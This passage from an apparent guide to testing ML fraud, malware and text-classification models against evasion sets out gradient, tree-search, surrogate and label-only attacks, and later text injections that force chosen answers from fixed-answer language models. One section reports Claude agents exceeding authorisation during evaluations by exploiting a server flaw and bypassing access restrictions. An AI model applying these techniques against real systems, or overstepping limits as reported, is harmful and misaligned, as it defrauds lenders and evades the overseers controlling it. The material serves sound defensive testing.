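There are good reasons to give the tester the model file, the training data and the scores, rather than only the access an outside applicant would have. A tester may have two weeks, while fraud groups can probe for months and share what they learn. Secrets also leak, and if an employee leaves with a copy of C, the lender can't reset it like a password. Attackers may not even need a copy. Marshall and colleagues warn that attacks prepared on another model can transfer to the real one. In that case the probing happens offline, so the owner sees no traffic from it.

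*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, rates what testers need for each part of an assessment. It rates the trained model, the training data and the evaluation data as critical for adversarial attacks on the model, meaning that testers can't complete that part satisfactorily without them. It also advises testers to report what they couldn't assess because they lacked access.

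Many people in industry object that tests with full access imitate an attacker who hardly exists. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which had failed to classify about 9,000 pages with confidence in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

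Real systems also have obstacles that laboratory tests leave out. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks that need many attempts. The system's response is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders can't read the gradients of a model that detects network intrusions and have no intended way to query it, so simple blind changes to the traffic are more practical.

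This evidence is a good reason to test simple tricks first, but it can't show that gradient attacks are absent. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently called it harmless. Victims who report an incident also rarely know how the attacker prepared the input. At the end of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)".

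An attacker can also find the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection by modelling an attacker who runs much the same search but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. Gradients mainly guide the search, so if random search would eventually find a flaw, a tester who uses gradients finds it sooner and more cheaply. The cost argument has also weakened since 2022, because AI agents can now write and run such a search for someone who couldn't write one.

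The lender can run both tests on C and report them separately. The first gives the tester only what an outside applicant has, and the 5% limit applies to that result. The second gives the tester full access, to measure the lender's exposure after a leak. If attacks succeed 3% of the time in the first test and 60% in the second, C passes for now, but its safety depends heavily on secrecy, so the lender should guard the file closely. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences which stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

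### Choosing which attacks to try

Even with a profile, the list of possible attacks is long. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automated way to rank them. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it with one attacker in mind, and the method converts the answers about feasibility and harm into numbers from 0 to 1.

For each type of attack, FRAME multiplies the ratings of the conditions that the attack needs, such as the ability to alter training data. It then takes a logarithm and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. Next it multiplies this feasibility by a success rate drawn from published attacks on similar systems, which gives a likelihood L. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack and combines them:

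L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

The final score is 10 × L × impact, capped at 10. For an attack on B, suppose the likelihood is 0.3 for an altured image file and 0.4 for a mask, and the impact is 0.9. The combined likelihood, L, is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the score is 5.2. Because of the rescaling, a score of 5 doesn't mean the same thing for every system.

The paper's formula for impact appears to contain an error. It multiplies together (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, so the score falls as harm gets worse, but the text describes a score that rises. The correct formula is probably 1 minus that product.

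If the attacker sees only the model's decisions, as C's applicants roughly do, FRAME gives a score of zero to attacks that need the model's output scores or internals. This is sensible for ranking what an outsider can do today, but assessing the insider requires a separate questionnaire.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems run by different organisations. One ranks product reviews in an online shop, and the chosen attacker posed as a buyer. FRAME gave its highest score, 5.98, to repeatedly rewriting a review and watching where it appeared. Practising on a surrogate model came second, at 5.59. Attacks that slow the system down or copy the model all scored below 3. The system's owners agreed with FRAME's ranking of the attacks. Three experts rated FRAME's overall accuracy across the six systems at 9 out of 10 on average.

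Those ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the experts saw FRAME's output before they judged it, and the evaluation compared the scores with opinions rather than with the results of attacks on the six systems. The success rates are also doubtful, because a language model extracted them from academic papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. More than half of the papers concern computer vision, and researchers tend to publish attacks that worked. The experts also noticed that the questionnaire has no question about the number of queries, a serious gap for C, where an applicant gets about five. FRAME can help a tester draw up a shortlist, but its scores can't replace the test or set the pass mark.

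MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, is more useful for turning a shortlisted attack into a scenario. Its case studies describe incidents and research exercises step by step. For example, the tester can follow a case about another company's face check and ask at each step whether the same move would work against B. A case also helps persuade an owner who thinks an attack is far-fetched. The catalogue can't show how common an attack is, because it contains only cases that someone discovered and chose to publish.

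### Testing without causing harm

If the tester sent 2,000 fraudulent applications to the live model, some could end up in C's monthly retraining data and poison the model. The tester should therefore attack a copy of any model that learns from its traffic. The Sandia paper suggests packaging the system in a software container, which lets testers change the code without risking the live service.

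A result from a copy counts only if the copy behaves like the live system. The tester should record the fingerprint of the model file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), the thresholds, the surrounding rules and the version of the code that prepares the inputs. The tester can then replay perhaps 1,000 recent applications, including many that scored near 60 and 80, and compare the scores and actions with those from the live system. If 12 applications get different actions because the copy's credit bureau data is out of date, the tester updates the data before starting the test.

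A few of the attacks that worked on the copy are worth trying on the live system, through test accounts that staff can recognise. The label marking these accounts should be in a field that C doesn't read, because otherwise C might treat them differently. The lender must also block payouts to the accounts, keep them out of the training data and use invented identities, since using a real person's identity could put a loan search on their credit file.

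The plan needs a stop rule and the name of someone who can apply it at any hour. For C, the test stops if money is paid out, if a real applicant's case changes, or if a test record appears in the training data. The tester should also fix the number of applications in advance, because a tester who can stop whenever the results look good can produce almost any success rate.

### Permission and legal cover

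Written consent should come from everyone whose system or data the test touches. For B, that means the lender, the vendor and, if the tester uses real photographs, whoever is responsible for them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues advise that the authorisation name the behaviour testers may challenge, as well as the computers. Permission to "test the loan website" doesn't clearly cover submitting false incomes or altering training records.

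This document is a hired tester's main legal protection. The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, for example, is aimed at unauthorised access and changes to computer material. People who test without a contract have to rely on policies that protect them less than they seem to. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't prevent a company from suing.

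US copyright law has an exemption for security researchers who break digital locks, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that it probably doesn't cover independent AI research with other purposes. Checking whether applicants can trick a credit model is security research, but checking whether the same model treats women unfairly may not be.

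HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, tried to fill part of this gap with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which gives organisations a standard way to authorise AI testing and protect the people who do it. It launched on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The safe harbor applies only to organisations that adopt it, and an organisation that does so can't give permission on behalf of a vendor that hasn't. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*, on its protections for security research, advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

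### When AI agents run the attacks

Testers increasingly let AI agents search for attacks, and an agent can go beyond what anyone authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An agent told to get a loan application past C could similarly exceed its authorisation if it found the lender's public website and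 applied there.

Telling the agent that it is in a simulation doesn't isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said the test environment had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents.

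The tester should therefore block outgoing connections at the network level. Before every run, the tester should check the block by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirming that the attempt fails. Live monitoring adds a second barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier meant to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The lender's alert should go to whoever is in charge of the stop rule.

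## Testing evasion of models that judge files, traffic and transactions

Once the tester has an attacker profile and a working copy of the model, they can start searching for changes to a file, a stream of network traffic or a loan application that make the model wrongly accept it. Each of these inputs can be changed in a huge number of ways, but the tester tries only the changes that the attacker could make.

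### Evasion as a search

Here x stands for the list of numbers that the model reads about a case. With s as the score and t as the blocking threshold, as before, the tester looks for the change δ that

minimises s(x + δ), where δ belongs to A

and A is the set of changes open to the attacker. The attack succeeds if s(x + δ) < t. Some models choose among several answers instead of giving one score. For these, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, take the model's score for the strongest other answer, subtract its score for the answer the attacker wants, and minimise the difference. Once the difference falls below zero, the model gives the attacker's answer.

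Two groups introduced gradient attacks on neural networks in 2013. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would alter the model's answer, while Biggio's group looked for the most confident wrong answer. The size of a change matters for images because a person may look at them. A fraudster cares about what the changes to an application cost, not how large they are. A tester of fraud or malware models should therefore usually aim for the lowest score, within limits based on cost. A score well below the threshold also leaves a margin for errors introduced when the tester turns the altered numbers back into a real file or application.

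### Gradients, for a tester who holds the model

A tester who holds a neural network can calculate its gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a tiny change in each input. Suppose a payment scores 84. The gradient is −12 for the age of the email account and +5 for the amount, with both inputs on a common scale, and the attacker can move each input by at most 0.5. The best first guess is to raise the age by 0.5 and lower the amount by 0.5, which should reduce the score by

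0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 points

The predicted fall in the score is the limit multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the inputs' gradients, so it tends to grow with the number of inputs. If a model had 100 inputs, each with a gradient of only 1, its score would fall by about 50 points under the same limit, even though no single input had moved far.

The fast gradient sign method takes this one step and stops. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time, because the prediction is accurate only close to the starting point:

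next x = P(x − a × sign of the gradient at x)

Here a is the step size, and P moves the result to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the set of allowed changes. Testers usually repeat the search from several random starting points, since one run can get stuck where no small step helps. The search requires no queries to the live system. Some models have misleading gradients, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

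### Tree-based models

Many fraud and credit models have no useful gradient because they consist of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a case and assigns it positive or negative points, and the model sums the points from hundreds of trees.

Suppose a small model starts every application at 10 points. One tree adds 30 if the email address is less than 30 days old, another adds 25 if the loan is above €9,500, and a third adds 20 if the application arrives between midnight and 5 a.m. An application that meets all three conditions scores 85. Lowering the loan from €10,000 to €9,900 doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. Lowering it to €9,500 removes 25 points at once, and waiting until morning removes another 20, which leaves 40.

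A gradient attack on a tree model leaves the input unchanged, so a careless tester could report a success rate of zero. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) therefore don't treat gradient results on XGBoost, a widely used program for building tree models, as valid estimates of robustness.

A tester who has the model file can read the cut-off points that a tree model uses for each field. The score depends only on which side of each cut-off a value falls, so the tester needs to try just one value from each interval between cut-offs. Six editable fields with 20 cut-offs each give 21⁶, or about 86 million, combinations, which a computer can check for a small model.

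For larger models, the tester can write the trees as equations and give them to a solver. According to *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026), Kantchelian and colleagues formulated the evasion of tree models as this kind of optimisation problem, searching for the smallest change that fools the whole set of trees. An exact search that finishes without finding an evasive change proves that none exists within the limits the tester set, which a gradient attack can't do. Exact searches can take too long on big models, so testers often use methods that need only the model's output, or train a neural network to imitate the trees and use its gradients.

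### Changes that match no real file or traffic

All these searches produce a list of numbers, but an attacker has to send a file, some traffic or a payment. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty for models that detect network attacks from traffic statistics. The number of packets, their average length and their total length depend on one another. If ten packets total 6,000 bytes, their average length is 600 bytes. A search that lowers the average to 400 without changing the other two numbers may fool the model, but no traffic can have those statistics. Changing the traffic can also defeat the attacker's purpose, since a flood of requests has to arrive quickly to overwhelm a server and may fail if it is slowed enough to look harmless.

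You et al. avoid impossible statistics by building the traffic one packet at a time, so that the totals and averages follow from the packets. Their program learns by trial and error and is rewarded both for getting past the detector and for keeping the properties that the attack needs. It evaded detection 92.78% of the time on average across three public datasets. The second reward relies on rules, such as requiring a high packet rate for a flood. Meeting these rules is weaker evidence that the attack still works than running the altered attack against a test server.

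Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for a realisable change, which is one an attacker could make to the real object while keeping it useful. First, the attacker must have a way to make the change. Adding code to a program is usually easy, while removing code may break it. Second, the altered object must still do its job, which the tester can check by running the same tests on the program before and after the change. Third, the object must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, the change must survive any processing applied before the object reaches the model. If a lender's form rounds incomes to the nearest €100, for example, an attack that depends on adding €37 is lost in the rounding.

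Meeting these conditions often alters other inputs as well. To add one harmless-looking feature to an Android app, an attacker may have to add the code that the feature calls, and that code brings features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η, so that the model receives

x + δ + η

instead of the intended x + δ. The side effects can push the score either way, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. The tester therefore has to rebuild the object, extract its features again and score the result.

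The same paper proves that a realisable attack can exist only if an attack on the numbers exists under the matching limits. So if an exact search over the numbers finds no attack, a tester doesn't need to build files. However, a successful attack on the numbers may have no real counterpart.

Pierazzi and colleagues also showed that evasion remains practical under these conditions. They used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Their program copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and only added code, so the malicious part stayed intact. It took a few minutes per app on average and evaded both DREBIN, a leading detector of the time, and a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion.

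Attacks that alter a model's input directly and attacks that alter the file itself can still have very different success rates. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested both on a Windows malware detector that converts each program into an image and updates every month to keep up with new malware. On malware from August to December 2024, PGD, which altered the image's pixels directly, evaded the detector every time. MalGuise, which rewrites parts of the program while keeping it functional, succeeded 13% of the time on average.

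PGD also used the model's gradients, whereas MalGuise used only the score the model gave, so realisability doesn't account for the whole gap. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against another detector, MalConv, so the gap isn't simply due to MalGuise being a weak tool. Li and colleagues suggest that their detector's image network is insensitive to small, local changes in a file. They also found that training the detector to resist one of the attacks didn't reliably protect it against the other. A vendor's figure for resistance to pixel changes is therefore of little use to a buyer worried about altered programs.

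Li and colleagues also limited their attacks to files that all nine detector versions in the study had caught. Each version catches a slightly different set of malware, so attack success rates for two versions may otherwise be based on different files. The restriction made the comparison fair, but left between 54 and 541 files per test, all of which the weakest version could already detect.

### Fixed, costly and linked fields

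Transactions and eligibility applications are easier to rebuild than programs because most of them are forms. Testers can write rules about the fields to define which changes are realisable. Some fields are fixed, such as a credit bureau's record, which the attacker can't alter. Others take money or effort to change. Linked fields have to change together.

Zeng and colleagues give a good example of linked fields from the loans of Lending Club, a US lender. The monthly instalment depends on the amount borrowed L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months n:

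instalment = L × r × (1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

A search that changes one field of a record must also update the fields that depend on it. For example, a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14, so if the search lowers the loan to $9,000, it must also lower the instalment to $298.93. The search must also keep each categorical field to a single category. Models usually store a card's type as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the card's own type and a 0 for every other type. Without this rule, a gradient search can easily produce a card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard.

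A tester can apply such rules after the attack, by discarding invalid records, or during it, by correcting the record at every step. Zeng and colleagues compared these approaches on a neural network, using the same data, attack and size limit. A further version of the attack also left unchanged any field that the attacker couldn't edit. The table gives the number of valid records for which the model's prediction changed, averaged over three runs.

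| Data | Rules applied afterwards | Rules applied during the search | Rules during the search, editable fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack changed thousands of the loan model's predictions, but nearly all the altered records broke a rule. A tester who filtered out the invalid records afterwards would have found about four valid attacks and might have called the model safe. An attacker who knows the instalment formula would alter records without breaking the rules.

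The loan attack produced more valid records when it could edit fewer fields. The paper's success shares imply that both versions of the search changed about 2,830 predictions, but when every field was editable, about a quarter of those records broke some other rule, for instance by listing more open accounts than total accounts. Applicants can't edit the bureau's account records, so restricting the search removed these errors without removing the attacks. For online payments, the restriction cut the number of valid records from 93.7 to 4.3, because the fields that mattered most to the model belonged to the platform. Results therefore depend heavily on the list of editable fields, and a tester who wrongly marks a field as fixed will make the model look stronger than it is.

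These counts include any change of prediction, so they are not attack success rates. Some may be good borrowers whom the model newly classed as likely to default, which no applicant would want. The limit on changes to the inputs was a distance on a standardised scale, which did not account for what each change would cost in money. Zeng and colleagues recommend adding limits based on money and the attacker's profit.

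Once changes have prices, the tester minimises s(x + δ) while keeping the total cost of δ at or below B. A change with no price can still cost the attacker money. A fraudster who asks for €5,000 instead of €8,000 gives up €3,000, which the tester should count as a cost.

Some evasions involve more than one record. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues mention a criminal who splits a large payment into several smaller ones that each look normal. A tester who alters one payment at a time will miss this evasion. The test should submit the whole series in order and count the evasion as successful only if enough of the money gets through.

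### Attacks from outside

A tester without access to the model's internals can't calculate gradients or read its decision trees, but can submit cases and see the results. If the system returns a score, the tester can estimate the gradient by slightly changing each input in turn and noting how the score changes. For a model with 75 inputs, each estimate takes 76 queries, including one for the unaltered case. Random and genetic searches often need fewer. They create a batch of altered cases, keep the ones with the best scores, and alter those again.

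If the system returns only a decision, the tester can look for the boundary by repeatedly halving the range between a refused input and an accepted one. Suppose a lender refuses a loan of €10,000 but accepts the same application for €2,000. The tester tries €6,000, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary. Five queries locate it to within €250, and ten to within €8. When the model takes many inputs, the tester also has to learn which direction leads across the boundary. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only decisions, estimates this direction by making small random changes near the boundary and recording which side each one falls on. These methods work for numbers but not directly for programs, because a file halfway between two programs is unlikely to run. Testers of antivirus products instead apply one edit after another, keeping the program working, until the product stops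 flagging it.

An attack that uses less information from the model can sometimes do more damage. Zeng and colleagues ran two attacks against an XGBoost model on a set of anonymised card payments. The model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.774 under Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only its decisions. HopSkipJump may have made larger changes to the payments, because it usually looks for the smallest change that works and doesn't stay within a fixed limit. Even so, a tester who had run only Square Attack would have reported a much more robust model.

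A tester can avoid most queries to the real system by training a surrogate model on similar data or on the real model's past answers. The tester uses the surrogate's gradients to craft adversarial inputs, then submits them to the real system. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did this with models that classify network traffic. They trained a small neural network to imitate each target's probabilities until the two agreed on 98 to 99% of ordinary cases. They then compared the attack with random noise of the same maximum size, in five runs of 1,000 test cases each.

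On traffic from internet-connected household devices, the attack changed XGBoost's decision in 64.7% of cases at the largest size limit, while random noise changed it in 26.1%. The surrogate's gradients were therefore useful against XGBoost, a tree model with no gradients of its own, but noise accounted for a good part of the 64.7%. For TabICL, another model in the study, the attack beat noise by 35.1 percentage points at the smallest limit on a different set of traffic, but by only 0.6 at the largest, where almost any change of that size would fool the model. Nassiri and colleagues allowed every input to change and say that the altered records may not correspond to real traffic, so these figures describe the models more than the danger to a network. The noise comparison takes little extra work, and any evasion test could include one.

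The best-known surrogate attack on a commercial product targeted Proofpoint's email filter. In 2019, researchers noticed that the filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it delivered. They collected the scores, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to learn which features of an email earned a better score. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers then evaded the real system. The weakness was listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2019-20634. Testers learned from the case to look for scores everywhere an outsider can see, including headers, error messages and log files, because an attacker can use leaked scores to build a surrogate even if the official answer is only "delivered" or "blocked".

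The table compares the methods. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but the number varies widely with the model and the limits on how the attacker can change the input.

| Method | What the tester needs | Queries to the real system | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The file of a neural network | None until the final check | Full access and little time |
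| Exact tree search | The file of a tree model | None until the final check | The model is small enough for the search to finish |
| Score-based | A score for each query | Often hundreds per case | The product shows scores, or the tester has a fast copy |
| Label-only | A decision for each query | Often more than with scores | The attacker sees only decisions and can try many times |
| Surrogate | Similar data, or a collection of past answers | As few as one per case, plus any used for training | The system is slow, limits attempts or raises alarms |

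Cost can rule out an attack method. Suppose a fraudster needs 500 queries to get past the lender's model C, and each stolen identity costs €200 and allows five attempts. The fraudster would need 100 identities, costing €20,000. That is too much for one €8,000 loan, but it could be worthwhile for a group that expects to reuse what it learns. The attacker profile should therefore include a budget for the whole campaign as well as for each case.

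### What malware tests have found

Researchers have tested malware detectors in this way more than most other decision-making models, partly because they can collect malicious files and check that the altered ones still run. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors. They trained all of them on the same data, from a collection of about 750,000 files, and attacked them with altered versions of 5,000 programs. The attacks rewrote unused parts of a file's header or inserted new content, including pieces of harmless programs. Each attack could use at most 500 queries, in batches of ten variants.

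A detector's accuracy on ordinary files was a poor guide to its resistance to evasion. A tree model that reads features chosen by experts and MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, both had an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 0.99. A network that treats the file as a picture scored 0.97. On a robustness scale from 0 to 1, based on how detection falls as the attacker changes more bytes, the tree model scored 0.80, MalConv 0.18 and the picture-based network 0.01.

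A neural network called BBDnn did nearly as well as the trees, with a robustness score of 0.79. It reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, while MalConv reads about two million. Some of its resistance may come from not reading content that the attacks added beyond that point. An attacker who knew this could concentrate on the start of the file, but the benchmark's general-purpose attacks did not adapt in that way.

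Commercial products tend to be harder to evade than research models. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) cites figures for an automated tool, MAB-Malware, whose developers reported evasion rates of 74 to 97% against open-source detectors and 32 to 48% against commercial antivirus products. Once a file gets through, the tool removes its changes one at a time and keeps only those that the evasion needs. Any tester could copy this step, which gives the developer who has to fix the detector one or two specific causes instead of a file with 40 edits.

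Commercial products usually combine several detectors, so attacking only one model can give a misleading picture of how well the product resists evasion. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) tests a system with three stages. It checks a file against 236 known malware patterns, passes it to a tree model that reads the file without running it, and sends uncertain cases to a neural network that studies how the program behaves in an emulator. The researchers altered 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families, for four attackers: one who knew nothing about the system, one who had the patterns, one who had the tree model, and one who had both.

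They prepared each attack using the components available to that attacker, or a surrogate, and then submitted the results to the full system. Attacking the full system directly would have taken too long, because at five seconds per analysis, 500 queries for each of 700 files would take about 20 days. Better-informed attackers evaded the system more effectively.

To save time, the system immediately accepts a file if the tree model's probability of malware is below a very low threshold, and blocks it if the probability is very high. Only files between the two thresholds go to the emulator. Widening the range of files that skip the emulator made the system faster but easier to evade, because an altered file that scores below the low threshold never reaches that last stage. A tester should look for such shortcuts in any system with several stages, including a bank's. If low-risk payments skip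 the fraud team, an attacker has to fool only the model that decides which payments are low-risk.

The experiment did not test every way to evade detection. The researchers altered files to get past only the first two stages, because there were no stable public tools for attacking the emulator stage. They also excluded files that caused processing errors. This keeps errors from distorting the comparison, but a company should count those files because its own system has to handle them. The lender's attachment scanner, for instance, delivers a file unscanned after 60 seconds.

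In 2019, researchers evaded Cylance's antivirus by adding text to malware. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a universal attack, meaning that the same addition works on many different files. The researchers had studied the product on their own computer and found that it strongly favoured files resembling a particular harmless program, so they took the text from that program. A universal change is more dangerous because the attacker does the difficult work only once. Testers learned from the case to try one change on many files as well as many changes on one file. The case also showed that exceptions developers add to prevent false blocks should be tested separately. According to Vassilev and colleagues, neither the Cylance nor the Proofpoint demonstration led to a known criminal attack.

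### Testing the lender's fraud score

The lender's tester starts on model C by writing down what an outside applicant can change and at what price.

| Field | Rule in the test |
|---|---|
| Stated income and employer | Free, but the income must be believable for the job |
| Loan amount | Every euro less counts as a euro of cost, and the instalment changes to match |
| Device | Another phone costs €50, and its model, system and screen size change together |
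| Address | Fixed, because it must match the credit bureau's record |
| Credit history | Fixed |

The lender has 200 applications that investigators confirmed as fraud and that were not used to train C. Before any changes are made to these applications, C flags 180 of them with a score of 60 or more, so the baseline detection rate is 90%. The true rate is probably lower, because the 200 don't include frauds that nobody discovered.

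An outside applicant gets only five attempts, too few for a label-only search, so the tester asks experienced fraud investigators which changes a criminal would try first. Before anyone sees a result, they agree on five combinations of free changes and the order in which to try them. The tester tries the combinations on each of the 180 flagged applications, using the copy of C, and stops work on an application when its score falls below 60. A second run allows changes costing up to €50.

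| | Flagged frauds that got through | Attack success rate | Frauds still flagged | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | – | – | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Free changes | 36 of 180 | 20% | 144 of 200 | 72% |
| Changes up to €50 | 90 of 180 | 50% | 90 of 200 | 45% |

The 90 include the 36 that needed only free changes. C clearly fails because its 20% exceeds the 5% limit the lender had set for this attacker. With 180 cases, chance could move the 20% by about six percentage points either way, which would still leave it well above the limit.

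The attacker's profit shows why the second run matters. With the same selfie-check odds, loan size and identity cost that lay behind the 5% limit, the expected profit per identity, for applications that C would otherwise have flagged, is

free changes: 0.20 × 0.5 × €8,000 − €200 = €600

changes up to €50: 0.50 × 0.5 × €8,000 − €250 = €1,750

Spending €50 nearly triples the profit, so a test restricted to free changes would have understated the threat. A group that makes €1,750 profit per identity could also recover €20,000 spent on searching for better changes after using 12 identities.

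The tester should repeat the free-change run with randomly chosen combinations. If random combinations got 30 of the 180 applications through, C would be unstable under almost any edit, and blocking the investigators' five combinations would achieve little. If they got only three through, C's weakness would lie in the fields the investigators chose. The tester can find those fields by undoing the changes one at a time in each successful application, as MAB-Malware does with files. If 28 of the 36 needed only a different employer, the lender would know that C relies on a field that anyone can fill in and nobody checks.

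## Testing models that read text and pick from fixed answers

The lender's tester could look for C's weak spot by undoing changes one field at a time. Model D, which answers requests for payment relief, has hardly any fields. Borrowers write it a letter, which can say anything, but D has only three possible answers: grant a three-month pause, refuse, or ask for documents.

### Why a closed list of answers looks safe

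D is a fixed-answer model, so it returns a probability for each answer on its list. The best-known model of this kind is Jev, made by TypeSafe. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev can answer a yes-or-no question, choose among 2 to 255 options, or rate a case on a scale of 2 to 10 levels.

A chatbot replies in free text, which the next program has to interpret and which can carry an attacker's instructions. A fixed-answer model can't pass on instructions this way. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that TypeSafe advertises this by describing every output as "constrained to the supplied options". D can't cancel a debt, whatever a borrower writes, because cancelling isn't on its list of answers.

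But a borrower who doesn't qualify for a pause only needs the model to answer "grant", which is on the list. Limiting the model to listed answers doesn't ensure that it bases its choice on the payment record rather than the borrower's wording.

Birur and colleagues tested seven models on a software security task. A scanner had flagged a real credential, such as a password, in some public code, and each model had to decide whether it was genuine. For each model, they needed 15 to 18 queries to find a sentence that changed the answer to "placeholder or test" when added after the code. They left the code and the credential unchanged, and every model returned an answer from its list.

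### The JevBreak study

The researchers took 240 records from a public collection of real decisions, 15 for each of 16 tasks. The tasks included routing customers' complaints, classifying contract clauses and judging whether a message was an attack. Each record had two to nine possible answers. The researchers tried to force every wrong answer on every record, a total of 990 combinations of record and target answer.

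The testers could only add text to the end of one field, which an outsider would normally fill in, and could see only the model's answer and probabilities. They first tried nine fixed texts, using one query for each. On average, these texts produced the wrong answer the testers had chosen 6.3% to 33.1% of the time, depending on the model.

They then ran a search of at most 256 queries per pair. A language model wrote text for each record, using up to four kinds of claim: where the original document ends, who has already ruled on the case, which answer is correct, and what the model should return. They kept additions that moved the probabilities in the right direction, and cut any parts that weren't needed. They counted a success only if a fresh query gave the same answer.

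Birur and colleagues report five measures. Each measure either excludes records the model got wrong before the attack or counts them as failures. Suppose D answers nine of ten requests correctly. Each request has two possible wrong answers, so the attacker has 18 pairs of a request and a wrong answer to try. The attacker forces both wrong answers on three requests, one wrong answer on two, and none on four. In 12 of the 18 pairs, D's original answer was above the threshold for automatic acceptance, and in two of those 12 the attacker's answer is also above it.

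| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | Share of pairs in which the attacker gets the chosen wrong answer | 8 of 18, or 44% |
| Reachable answer share | Share of a record's wrong answers that the attacker can force, averaged over records | 44% |
| Full control | Share of records on which the attacker can force every wrong answer | 3 of 9, or 33% |
| Accuracy under attack | Share of all records that the model answers correctly and on which no attack works | 4 of 10, or 40% |
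| Threshold exposure | Of the pairs that started above the threshold, the share that end on the attacker's answer, also above it | 2 of 12, or 17% |

Targeted success and reachable answer share are equal here because every request has the same number of wrong answers. They can differ when that number varies.

The table shows four of the measures for the seven models, alongside their ordinary accuracy.

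| Model | Accuracy before attack | Targeted success | Reachable answer share | Full control | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 36.9% | 20.2% | 39.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 41.2% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 64.6% | 39.6% | 10.8% |
| clef (Cloudflare) | 95.4% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
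| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 77.2% | 1.7% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |

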